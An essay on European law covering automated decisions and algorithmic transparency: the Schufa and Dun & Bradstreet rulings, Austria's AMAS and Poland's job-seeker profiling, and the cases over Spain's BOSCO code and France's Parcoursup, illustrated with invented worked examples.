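For software that ranks people, however, a counterfactual explanation can reveal a strange rule better than the code does. In the invented Italian example, the highest-ranked teacher, Anna, was sent to Rome in September, and in November the lowest-ranked, Carla, got the post in Bari that both wanted. If Anna's score had been 60 instead of 90, Carla would have taken the last post in September, and Anna would have been at the top of the list when Bari became free. Telling Anna that she lost Bari because her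 score was too high would have given her the argument she needed against the order of the phases.

The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. The EU Court answered that she can check her own data under the general right of access. If the company gave the operator a profile that it never showed her, she can also demand that profile and an explanation of why it differs from what she received. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list or give her a right to other people's scores for comparison. She is entitled to a true explanation but largely depends on an authority or a court to verify it.

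The Dutch black-box rulings go further in this respect, because they let an objector have an expert examine the choices, data and assumptions. In Spain and France, claimants have used public access laws to seek the code itself. The GDPR does not prevent either approach.

### How a court handles trade secrets

Austrian law favoured Dun & Bradstreet, because a provision of the data protection act excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The EU Court held that the GDPR precludes such a provision. Protection of personal data is not absolute, and trade secrets and copyright in software also deserve protection. But these interests must be weighed in each case, and a legislature may not fix the result in advance. The weighing also must not leave the person with no information at all.

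A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. The EU Court took this method from an earlier ruling on evidence that contains personal data. Under that ruling, a national court may examine the material itself and order full or partial disclosure, as far as the person needs it to exercise her rights effectively.

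In Vera's case, a judge might see the whole formula and decide that she needs the two counterfactual statements and the fact that years at an address count, but not the exact weights. The company could keep its competitors from copying the model, and Vera could still dispute the bill. If she claimed that the model discriminated against migrants, the weight of the address might become essential, and the judge could decide differently.

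The method creates a problem for equality of arms, because the judge may base a ruling on material that one side wrote and the other has never read. The Vienna court had asked what rights the person should have in that situation, but the EU Court did not spell them out. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive offers a possible model in its rules for lawsuits over stolen secrets. A court may limit access to confidential documents to a small group, which must include at least one person from each party and that party's lawyer. If Vera's lawyer and an expert could examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality, they could point out errors that the judge might miss.

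Public bodies have a weaker claim to secrecy than Dun & Bradstreet did. Italy's Council of State held in 2019 that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires, and the EU Court's balancing test lets national courts keep that rule. A municipality also cannot leave the duty to explain to its supplier, because the GDPR places that duty on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how the data are processed. A municipality that buys a program and runs it on its own files is normally the controller, so it needs a contract that gives it the information it must explain.

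### Scores and statutes in public administration

Genicot expects *Schufa* to affect every situation in which one organisation, private or public, uses a score produced by another. If a national agency scores households for the risk of undeclared income, and a town suspends the benefits of nearly everyone who scores above 80, the agency makes an automated decision when it calculates the score. It needs a statute with the safeguards that the EU Court listed, and it must explain the score to the household. Before *Schufa*, the agency could have argued that it only advised the town.

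If the same office calculates the score and makes the decision, the argument about a gap in protection no longer applies, since the office has all the information. The broad reading of "decision" should still apply, because the judges based it on the wording and purpose of Article 22 as well as the involvement of a third party. Whether or not the same office does both, it is open to question how freely officials decide when they see a score before they see the person, as in the dispute over the Austrian employment service.

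It is less clear whether Article 22 covers selection for an inspection. Many scores only determine which files an official opens first, and a routine check may not affect a person significantly enough for the article to apply. The Dutch data protection authority relied on this distinction in its 2024 advice, which allowed such selection without specific legislation as long as it had no other significant effects. An agency that withholds payments while it investigates would struggle to meet that condition. Calling the score a "signal" would not help the agency, because under *Schufa* the name matters less than how officials use the score.

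States can still use automated fraud detection. Recital 71 mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a statute may authorise, and Article 23 lets legislators restrict the right to an explanation for tax and social security purposes if the law specifies the scope of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse. A government could argue, as the Dutch state did in the SyRI case, that publishing its fraud indicators would help fraudsters. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, however, a statute that required authorities to reject every request without examining the individual case would be hard to defend.

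The rulings help people only in some cases. If an official makes a genuine decision of their own, Article 22 does not apply, and neither does the right to an explanation as the EU Court interpreted it. The person must then rely on the national duty to give reasons. An organisation also has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and up to three for complex ones, while the deadline for challenging a German administrative decision is one month. A claimant who waits for the explanation before appealing may miss that deadline, so it is safer to appeal first and add the arguments when the explanation arrives.

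A breach of Article 22 also does not by itself restore a benefit. National law determines whether a court annuls the decision, and the office may be able to have an official decide the case again lawfully and reach the same result.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions for automated decisions. It would also have widened the contract exception to include decisions that a human could have made. This would have made it easier for a phone operator to justify a refusal like CK's, but would hardly have affected public offices.

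Another part of the proposal could have hurt people in disputes with public bodies more. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abused the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A benefits office could have used this against someone who wanted an explanation in order to prepare an appeal. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft of 20 February, would instead require the office to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit, neither of which resembles an ordinary appeal.

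Several member states also resisted the new structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April from the Presidency, which chairs the negotiations, reports that their delegations demanded a text that preserves the prohibition with limited exemptions and the article's "rights-based nature". The Presidency moved the clarification on contracts to a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

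By June it had presented five compromise texts and asked for a mandate to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The heads of state and government had called for agreement before the end of 2026. The Council did not settle its position until 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, as Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany objected to the rules on cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment, among other things.

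Parliament has been slower. In *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Ströbele Romero described its camps as still far apart in early October. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that rates members on privacy. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can't start until then, so the legislators will miss the 2026 deadline.

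Even the Commission's wording would probably leave *Schufa* intact, because it keeps the terms the EU Court interpreted in that case, "decision" and "based solely on automated processing", and still allows such decisions only under listed conditions. A narrower definition of "decision" would be a greater threat to the ruling, because a credit agency could again pass on a score and deny making a decision.

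## Austria and Poland: sorting the unemployed by predicted chances

Unlike a bank that buys a credit score, the employment services of Austria and Poland calculated their own scores for unemployed people. They used the scores to decide what help each person could get, but gave an adviser the final say. In Austria, the parties argued for five years about whether advisers really had the final say. In Poland, where every job centre used such a system from 2014 to 2019, researchers could see how often officials used this power.

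### How the Austrian model worked

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), began work in 2016 on software that estimates how likely a job seeker is to find work. The system, called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), produces a risk score. The AMS piloted it from the end of 2018 and planned to require advisers to use it from 1 January 2021.

*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documents the method. The software estimates a short-term chance, which is the probability that someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and a long-term chance, which is the probability of at least 180 days in the next two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% go into the high group, people with a long-term chance below 25% into the low group, and everyone else into the medium group.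 The model has separate estimates for the start of a registration and for set points during it, every three months at first.

The estimates are based on sex, age, nationality, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, the regional labour market, and the person's work and AMS registrations over the previous four years. The categories are coarse, with three age groups, three levels of education, and two types of occupation (production and services).

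The developers used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each characteristic and converts the sum into a probability. The published equation for the short-term chance at the start of a registration subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, 0.13 for being 30 to 49, 0.70 for being 50 or older, 0.15 for care duties and 0.67 for a health impairment. The deduction for care duties applies only to women.

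### One person's score

Jana, an invented job seeker, is 35, Austrian and looks after a small child. She finished an apprenticeship and worked in a shop in a district with a good labour market. She has had a job for most of the past four years and registered with the AMS once, for a short time. If her weights add up to *x*, her predicted chance is 1 / (1 + e^−x).

| | Jana | Jana without care duties | The child's father, with the same record |
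|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 | −0.14 | – |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Apprenticeship | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| Registered in one earlier year | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Care duties | −0.15 | – | – |
| Sum | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Short-term chance | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| Group | medium | high | high |

The care weight alone moves Jana out of the high group. This may help her, because the AMS meant to spend most on the medium group. But a similar weight could move a woman just above the lower cut-off into the low group, where she would lose access to expensive training. She could not check this, because the documentation gives only the short-term equation and the low group depends on the long-term one.

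Oddly, people who registered as unemployed in earlier years get a higher score. One year with a registration adds 0.65, two years add 1.19, and three or more add 1.98. This is probably because seasonal workers register every winter and are back at work by spring. For some people, a counterfactual explanation would have to include the statement that their predicted chances would be better if they had been unemployed more often.

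### Accuracy and support

The developers compared the forecasts with outcomes in 440,000 registrations that had a complete four-year record. At the start of the registration, the model put 4% of them in the low group, and 85% of this group failed to reach 180 days of work in two years. It put 32% in the high group, and 80% of these found enough work. The model was wrong about roughly 2,600 of the 17,600 registrations it placed in the low group. The developers seem to have estimated the weights from these same registrations, so the figures may overstate the model's accuracy. They also do not cover the medium group.

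Results differed widely between groups. The model put 39% of men but only 21% of women in the high group at the start. Of 8,000 registrations in Vienna by people with gaps in their record, it put 29% in the low group and none in the high group. The share in the low group also rose with time on the register, to 45% after a year and 65% after two.

The AMS expected people in the high group to find work quickly with little help and offered the medium group the full range of support. People in the low group kept access to 90 to 95% of the measures but not to costly specialist training, according to the trade site PPC Land. In a text for clients, the AMS wrote that outside providers would take over intensive support for the low group, freeing advisers' time for the medium group and for job placement.

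### The ban and the first two rulings

On 16 August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited AMAS from 1 January 2021 unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. The authority's reasons appear in the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) judgment *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The authority considered the score an "informational added value" that a statute had to authorise expressly. It also considered that AMAS made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Internal guidelines gave advisers the final say, but in its view they did not bind the AMS and nobody could check whether advisers followed them.

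The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It held that Article 22 covers only decisions without any human involvement. The authority had warned that advisers with shortened appointments would routinely adopt the score. The judges replied that this concerned how well the AMS supervised its staff, not whether the system was lawful.

The Supreme Administrative Court set this ruling aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the EU Court's *Schufa* judgment. It agreed that the AMS had a legal basis for processing the data, because the employment service statute lists the data the AMS may use and describes the agency's task clearly enough. The statute did not need to mention profiling. But the court found the lower court's reading of Article 22 too narrow. The test in *Schufa* was whether a third party "draws strongly" on a score, and the Austrian judges applied it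 to a body that uses its own score. AMAS would be an automated decision if the score largely determined which group a person was placed in.

The adviser's final say did not rule out an automated decision, because the bank in *Schufa* had also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them. Whether the score was decisive mattered because the Supreme Administrative Court found nothing in the employment service statute that would authorise an automated decision.

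### The ruling of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. As PPC Land reports, the judges found that an adviser always interviewed job seekers before assigning them to a group. Advisers' training covered factors the software had no data on, such as motivation, debts, housing and the details of a qualification. Advisers were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the score when their own assessment differed, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. They could also read an explanation of each classification and ask a colleague appointed for this purpose to check it.

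The AMS also tracked how often advisers changed the score, so it could step in if an adviser accepted every result. Clients could complain to an ombudsperson, and advisers had to record any disagreement. The court saw no indication that advisers would still treat the score as decisive, and concluded that their involvement was substantive.

The AMS's own training slides (2020) call the score a "second opinion" and say that advisers decide, with two exceptions: where an AMS rule fixes the group, as for young people or people with a promised job, and where the result of a separate "perspective check" differs from the adviser's assessment. Both exceptions limit the adviser, but neither leaves the decision to the model. Although the slides call the score a second opinion, the guidelines made it the starting point of the interview.

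The larger weakness is that the judges relied on how the AMS had designed its controls, with little evidence of their results. PPC Land's account gives no figure for how often advisers in the pilot changed a score. Such figures should have existed, because in 2019 the responsible ministry promised that a research institute would observe the system in practice and report regularly (BMASGK's *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet). But the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 because the ban also covered storing the data, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The judges may therefore have had no usage data to examine.

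According to VOL.AT, the annulment of the ban is final. The AMS had lost almost all of the approximately 2.5 million euros it invested. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said he would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

No job seeker was a party to these proceedings, and a job seeker would have found it hard to challenge her grouping in court. The Supreme Administrative Court classified the advice as a private-law service, which does not end in an administrative decision, and the statute gives nobody a right to a particular support plan. Jana could have learned her score, read most of the method and had her objection put on file, but she had no decision about her group to appeal.

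### Points and profiles in Poland

The Polish system was a rule-based algorithm that did not predict anything. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reconstruct it in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* from the questionnaire and the scoring rules. The software took the answers to 8 of its 24 questions from the register, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant that a person was supposedly harder to employ. Being a woman added one point. People with up to 22 points were assigned to the first profile, those with 23 to 59 to the second, and those with more than 59 to the third.

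Many of the points were given for attitudes. A man who said he had registered mainly for health insurance got 4 points. He got another 4 if he would not have registered had he been insured another way, and 7 if he thought the job centre should find him work. These three answers put him 8 points short of the second profile.

The second profile gave access to the widest range of training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. The first offered mainly job placement. The 300,000 to 400,000 people a year in the third profile could in practice get almost nothing, although they kept their health insurance without having to look for work. The labour ministry had tuned the formula on pilot data to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and later changed these targets to 15%, 70% and 15%. Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives actual shares of 2%,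 65% and 33%. Nobody had tested whether the profiles matched people's needs, which was what the statute required.

The ministry kept the formula secret, arguing that the unemployed would otherwise manipulate their answers. An online journal published the leaked questionnaire in 2014, and a watchdog group, the Panoptykon Foundation, sued for the scoring rules and won.

The Polish ombudsman (RPO) challenged the legislation, objecting in *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal* that it allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees. In its ruling of 6 June 2018 in case K 53/16, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that let the minister decide by regulation which data the profiling used, because the constitution requires a statute for this. It gave the legislature 12 months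 before the provision lapsed. The Tribunal sided with the government on the ombudsman's other main point, holding that the constitution does not require a separate appeal against the profile.

The ruling was narrow, since Parliament could have met the objection by copying the minister's list of data into the statute while keeping the points secret. Austria's employment service statute did not contain the weights either, but it already listed the data, which is one reason the AMS fared better on this issue. The Polish government dropped the profiling in 2019, after the state audit office had also called the exclusion of the third profile discriminatory.

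### What shows that a person decided

*Schufa* and the Austrian remand both depend on how much an official relies on the software, but neither court said how to prove that reliance. The *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" and warn organisations against fabricating it. Italy's rule against decisions by algorithm alone likewise requires a person who can check and reject the output.

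On paper, Poland met that standard. The software only recommended a profile, and the caseworker could choose another. But caseworkers changed fewer than 4 in 100 profiles, according to *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022). From that figure alone, a court would probably have found very little human involvement, even though the rules provided for it.

Some Polish caseworkers influenced the profile by choosing which answers to enter, and the statistics did not record this as disagreement with the software. This is a kind of human involvement, but it does not help the unemployed person, whose file shows a computed score and no sign that an official shaped it.

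The form also discouraged caseworkers from disagreeing with the recommended profile, because they had to give reasons for departing from it but not for accepting it. An office under pressure has an obvious incentive to accept the recommendation, and an agency can raise or lower its override rate by changing which choice caseworkers must explain.

A higher override rate is not necessarily better. At the Austrian hit rate, 15 of every 100 people in the low group would have found enough work. Suppose one adviser moves 4 of the 100 to a higher group, and all 4 are among those 15. A second adviser moves 15 people chosen almost at random, about 2 of whom would have found enough work. The second adviser overrides the software almost four times as often but corrects fewer of its errors.

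A court would learn more from the cases where the official and the software disagree. An agency could have advisers write down their own assessment before they see the score. Suppose the two assessments differ in 200 interviews. If the final group matches the software's in 190 of them, the score is decisive, regardless of the guidelines. If it matches in 80, the advisers are treating the score as one opinion among others. The AMS could not have measured this with AMAS as designed, because the interview began with the score.

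*How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system in the Journal of European Social Policy, finds that the policy caseworkers carry out, the organisation they work in, their professional standards and the technology itself all affect how well they oversee the software. Earlier work had mostly attributed over-reliance on software to the limits of human attention and judgment. The Austrian data protection authority had likewise cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a recommendation without using their discretion. Training, on which the Federal Administrative Court placed much weight, can help with habits of mind but does little about short appointments or a form that requires reasons only when an adviser disagrees with the software.

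Before a system starts, a court can review little beyond rules, training plans and pilot results. Once it is running, a judge can ask how often staff overrode it, by office and by group. If the public body never collected those figures, the judge can count that against it, much as the Italian Council of State did when the education ministry could not explain its software. Applying this to the AMS would be harsh, because it deleted its records to comply with the regulator's ban.

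## Spain and France: public access to the code

In Spain, the foundation Civio, which investigates public institutions, spent seven years seeking the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. France recognised source code as a public document by statute in 2016, but parliament later made an exception for the criteria universities use to select students. A student union challenged the exception before the constitutional court.

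### How BOSCO checks an application

The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) summarises the rules for the discount, the *bono social*. A household qualifies if its income is below a limit that depends on its size and rises in special circumstances, such as a disability. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on the minimum retirement or permanent disability pension. The discount was 35% on the energy part of the bill, or 50% for households with lower incomes.

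The applicant sends a form to an electricity supplier, which enters the household's data on the ministry's website within five working days. BOSCO checks the data against official records. Within another five working days, the supplier sees one of three results: the applicant meets the requirements, does not meet them, or cannot be checked. The supplier does not see the applicant's tax data, which protects her privacy. But BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that she does not meet the requirements, so she does not learn which one she failed.

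BOSCO is a rule-based algorithm, and the supplier must follow its result. In November 2024, Spain's data protection authority classified it as making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It is a clearer example of automated decision-making than *Schufa*, where the bank could have departed from the score.

A person who disagrees with a refusal must complain to the consumer protection services. In *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* (El Derecho, 2026), the lawyer Susana de la Sierra explains that applicants cannot go to an administrative court because BOSCO's result resembles a preparatory step and the final act is a private company's decision about a bill.

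### The errors Civio reported

All existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018 under stricter rules, and BOSCO checked their applications. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by FSFE, which campaigns for free software, reports that about 1.5 million people got the discount, compared with 2.4 million before and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These figures do not measure software errors, because some people lost the discount under the new rules and others may never have applied.

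Better evidence came from people who contacted Civio after a refusal. The FSFE cites a retired widow who, it says, was entitled to the discount because of her status, even if her income was too high. This does not quite fit the rules in the judgment, which exempt certain pensioners from the income limit but not widows as such. The Tribunal Supremo records Civio's more general complaint that BOSCO refused widows and asked large families for a consent that the rules did not require.

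Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* says that the foundation revealed the errors in 2019, so it found them without the code. It wanted the code to check for others. *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), a Spanish commentary on the case, puts the number of vulnerable people affected by configuration errors in the thousands. The judges gave no number and did not decide whether BOSCO had wrongly refused anybody, because Civio had sued for information, not a discount.

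### Seven years of litigation

On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the transparency council, which handles disputes over public information. In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected as intellectual property.

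The ministry handed over two documents. The "functional analysis" described what the program did and how. The other listed typical applicant situations and the program's response to each.

In December 2021 a court in Madrid held that these documents were enough to see how BOSCO worked. It dismissed Civio's claims about errors and reasoned that anyone who was refused could challenge the refusal in the administrative courts. It added that if BOSCO could not check an applicant, the office would ask her for documents and decide from those. Under the rules that the Tribunal Supremo later quoted, however, complaints go to the consumer services, and the supplier must reject an application that BOSCO cannot check.

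The National High Court (Audiencia Nacional) dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024 and ordered it to pay costs. By then the transparency council had changed its mind about access to algorithms. It withdrew from the case instead of defending its 2019 decision before the Supreme Court, leaving the state to continue alone.

### Copyright against the public interest

The state's first argument was copyright. Spain's transparency act allows a public body to withhold information if disclosure would harm a listed interest, such as intellectual property. The body must justify any refusal, keep it proportionate, and consider whether a greater interest favours access.

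The Tribunal Supremo agreed that copyright protected BOSCO's code, a point Civio conceded at the hearing. The court reasoned that copyright rewards authors and lets them recover their investment, which encourages them to create more. It found that these aims carry little weight for a program that the administration created itself, under a legal duty, to perform a public task. Because BOSCO decided who received a discount meant to fight energy poverty, the court held that the mere risk of someone using the code without permission could not outweigh the interest in access to it.

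The judges also considered who had made the request, and found that Civio acted as a social watchdog, a role that the European Court of Human Rights has recognised in its rulings on access to information. Anyone may request public information in Spain without giving a reason, but a court can take the reason into account when it weighs the interests.

This reasoning would apply less easily to software that a company wrote and still sells. Italy's 2017 ruling on the teacher transfer program gave a union access to code written by a private company, but the union was defending its members' own interests. A Spanish court would have to weigh the company's investment and might let Civio see the code only under conditions.

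### The security argument

The state's second argument was security. The ministry's IT department warned in a technical report that an attacker could study the code to find unknown flaws, and might then reach data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government body for information security, reported that disclosing any program's code makes its weaknesses more serious.

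Spain's Supreme Court could not reopen the facts, so it accepted that disclosure carried a risk. But it faulted the lower courts for not weighing that risk against the interest in access, as the statute requires. If disclosure increases the risk for every program, and the risk alone justifies a refusal, nobody could ever obtain any public code.

The judges then weighed it themselves. The code contained no personal data. Publication can also improve security, because it gives officials a reason to write careful code and lets outsiders report flaws. The Spanish government had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

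The comparison with Radar COVID is only partly convincing. The judges said that public bodies can usually foresee the risks and design their software accordingly, which helps with future programs but not with BOSCO, which went into use in 2017. They also called BOSCO's operation narrow, although the ministry's experts had warned that attackers could use it to reach connected tax and social security databases. The ministry could address this concern by having specialists look for and fix flaws before it releases the code. The judgment does not rule this out, but it sets no deadline.

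### What the court meant by transparency

The Tribunal Supremo described a principle of "algorithmic transparency", under which public bodies must give people access to the main features of the algorithms they use or, in some cases, to the source code. It derived the principle from the constitutional right of access to public records. It also connected this access with democratic control of the administration, because people in what it called a digital democracy need the information to understand, check and take part in public decisions.

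An error in BOSCO affects every applicant in the same position, while an official who misreads a rule harms only the people whose files she handles. Spanish public bodies must give reasons for automated decisions too, and the judges held that the reasons for a BOSCO result lie in how the programmers set its criteria. No independent authority checked such programs, so without the code the public had to trust the ministry's description.

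The court therefore found the functional analysis insufficient and concluded that Civio must have access to the "algorithm". The judgment's wording is open to criticism because the judges define source code as an algorithm written in a programming language, but later use the two terms interchangeably. A functional analysis is a description of the algorithm, so on a literal reading Civio already had what the court awarded.

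The answer to this criticism is that the analysis describes what the programmers were supposed to build, while only the code shows what they built. The court wanted Civio to be able to compare the program's actual instructions with the law, and its order clearly refers to the source code. The loose wording could still cause trouble if a ministry in a later case offers a flow chart and calls it the algorithm.

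The court's order on source code does not extend to every algorithm that public bodies use and that affects citizens, though the duty to explain may. Civio's account says that the ruling now applies to all such algorithms. The judges said that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to the source code, and they based the result on several features of BOSCO: it decides automatically, gives no reasons, affects people in need and belongs to the state. A program that helps a ministry plan road repairs has at most the last of these features.

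### Waiting for the code

The ministry had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report for that year, which lists enforcement of the Supreme Court's order as a goal for 2026. The foundation publishes the documents from the case on its project page, and the most recent is the judgment. The page contains neither the code nor any findings from it, so the errors of 2019 remain the only ones Civio has documented there.

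The delay is not unusual. In the same report, Civio counts more than a thousand decisions on public information that Spanish authorities failed to carry out between 2015 and March 2025. A right to the code helps people on low incomes less if the ministry can postpone delivery without consequences while BOSCO keeps deciding their applications.

### Should public code count as a regulation?

Civio had also argued that BOSCO was the real regulation for applicants, because the ministry had translated the rules into code and the code settled each application. Accepting this argument would have ended the copyright dispute, because Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations, administrative acts or their official translations. The state replied that the requirements are in the electricity act and a royal decree, and that BOSCO only checks whether applicants meet them. The Tribunal Supremo agreed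 with the state that BOSCO was neither an administrative act nor a regulation.

Spanish lawyers had been debating the question for years. The administrative lawyer Andrés Boix Palop argued in 2020 that the algorithms that public bodies base their decisions on are regulations in substance, because they determine in advance how officials will treat an unlimited number of people. On this view, a ministry would have to consult the public before introducing such a program and publish it like any other regulation. People could then challenge it directly in court, and a judge could annul it for everyone.

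Opponents answer that code has no legal force of its own. If BOSCO refuses someone who meets the requirements of the decree, the decree prevails and the refusal is wrong. Treating the code as a regulation might even protect the mistake, because the ministry could then present the mistake as a rule. Consultation on every update would also delay corrections.

Each side is right about part of BOSCO's work. Where the decree is precise, correct code adds nothing to it. But legal texts have gaps, and a program must produce a result for every case. Suppose a man dies in March and the decree does not say whether his earnings for January and February count towards his widow's household income. A programmer has to choose, and the choice will apply to every widow in the same position. An official would normally need the power to issue rules to make that choice for everyone. A ministry could publish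 these choices in plain language, consult on them and leave the rest of the code to its engineers.

In April 2019, Italy's Council of State came closer to Boix's position by treating an algorithm as a general administrative rule that must be public, reasonable and open to full judicial review. The Spanish court required disclosure of the code but did not call it a rule, so it did not open the code to the same review. If Civio finds an error in the code, it cannot simply ask a judge to annul the faulty line. It would have to persuade the ministry to fix it, or help people who were refused file individual complaints.

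Access to the code may not include the right to publish it. The Supreme Court suggested that the ministry could reduce the risk to its copyright by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or by requiring confidentiality. The court's order contains no such condition. If the ministry imposed one, Civio could still check BOSCO, but other researchers could not check Civio's findings.

### Parcoursup and the universities' criteria

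French law gives a broader right of access. The Digital Republic Law of 2016 lists source code among the documents that public bodies must release on request in certain circumstances. The FSFE notes that French courts have still blocked access in some cases. Campaigners later used this right to obtain code for the French benefits model.

France has used Parcoursup, its national platform for admission to higher education, since 2018. Applicants list the courses they want without ranking them. A committee of teachers for each course ranks its applicants. The platform then adjusts these rankings to meet quotas, such as those for students on scholarships, and sends out offers. When applicants decline their offers, it sends new ones to others.

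The ministry published the code for the national part in 2018. The code shows how the platform combines the rankings, but not why a committee ranked an applicant 900th. Committees with thousands of files may use a spreadsheet or similar software to calculate a first ranking from school marks. Critics call these calculations "local algorithms".

The 2018 statute behind Parcoursup protected the committees' deliberations. A university met its transparency duties if it told applicants that they could ask for the criteria and the educational reasons for the decision on their application. The student union UNEF requested a university's local algorithm, but the French Council of State held in June 2019 that only applicants could obtain such information. UNEF then argued in another case that the statute was unconstitutional.

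In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, derived a right of access to administrative documents from Article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. Article 15 entitles society to hold public officials to account. Parliament may limit the right of access in the general interest if the limit is not disproportionate. The judges accepted that keeping deliberations secret protects the independence of the university committees that assess applicants. They also noted that a university may not decide by algorithm alone, because a committee has to assess each applicant's merits, and that applicants can obtain the reasons for the decision.

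But these arguments did not justify withholding the criteria from everyone else once admissions were over. The judges therefore upheld the statute on the condition that every university publish, after each admissions round, the criteria it applied and the extent to which it used algorithms.

The French students' union UNEF won a ruling that all universities must publish the criteria they use to assess applicants, but it did not obtain the local algorithms. The criteria alone don't show how a university ranks applicants, because the ranking also depends on the weight given to each criterion.

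| | Maths | French | Maths counts 60% | Maths counts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Léa | 14 | 10 | 12.4 | 12.0 |
| Hugo | 11 | 14 | 12.2 | 12.5 |

If a university publishes only "marks in maths and French", its description is accurate in both cases, even though Léa is ahead in one and Hugo in the other. Publication after the admissions round is also too late to help either of them, though it helps the next year's applicants.

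The ruling also assumes that committees actually assess each file. The Polish job centres showed that people may not exercise judgement even when a rule requires it. A university's published report would be more useful if it included how often the committee had departed from the calculated ranking.

The two countries protect different things partly because the decisions differ. In Spain, the decree fixes who gets the electricity discount, so the ministry has no deliberations to protect. In France, teachers who choose among applicants exercise judgement, and might do so less freely if their discussions became public. That is a stronger reason to keep the discussions secret than to keep a formula secret, because a committee that has settled on a 60% weight for maths has finished deliberating on that point.

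### Code and individual explanations

French applicants can get an explanation of their own case, while Civio won access to the rules applied to every applicant. An explanation and access to the rules each reveal faults that the other misses. Suppose BOSCO refuses Rosa, an invented widow whose income is below the limit. BOSCO first checks whether a pensioner receives the minimum retirement pension and, if she does not, refuses her without checking her income. Rosa would learn from an explanation that she does not receive that pension, which is true, and she might give up. Someone who reads the code can see that the income check is missing for all pensioners in her position.

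Suppose the code is correct, but the tax records still include the earnings of Rosa's late husband. An expert could study the program and find nothing wrong, but Rosa would notice the mistake at once if the ministry told her which income it had used.

| Fault | What the code reveals | What an explanation to Rosa reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The program skips the income check for some pensioners | the fault, and everyone it can affect | a reason that looks valid |
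| The tax records include her late husband's earnings | nothing | the wrong figure |
| The supplier entered the wrong household size | nothing | the wrong number |
| The decree itself is unfair to widows | that the program follows the decree | which rule excluded her |

A counterfactual explanation could give Rosa reason to suspect the program, for example if the ministry told her that she would have received the discount had she not declared a pension. But a ministry that does not know about the fault has no reason to choose that explanation.

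Rosa can understand a letter, whereas she would need an expert to read the code. The expert may also need more than the code, as in Italy's teacher transfer case. But an organisation that finds a fault in the code can help people who never complained.

In 2018 Civio asked for the version of the code then in use, but the Supreme Court's order refers only to the source code of BOSCO, without specifying a version. If the ministry delivers a newer version, Civio can check how the program treats applicants now, but not whether it made errors in 2018.

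## Passenger records and police data: limits on systems that learn

A ministry that keeps old versions of a program such as BOSCO can show which rules it applied on a given day. That is much harder if the program changes its own rules between decisions. France's Conseil constitutionnel dealt with this problem in 2018, the EU Court in 2022 and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2023. All three courts were reviewing legislation rather than a learning system's decision about a particular person.

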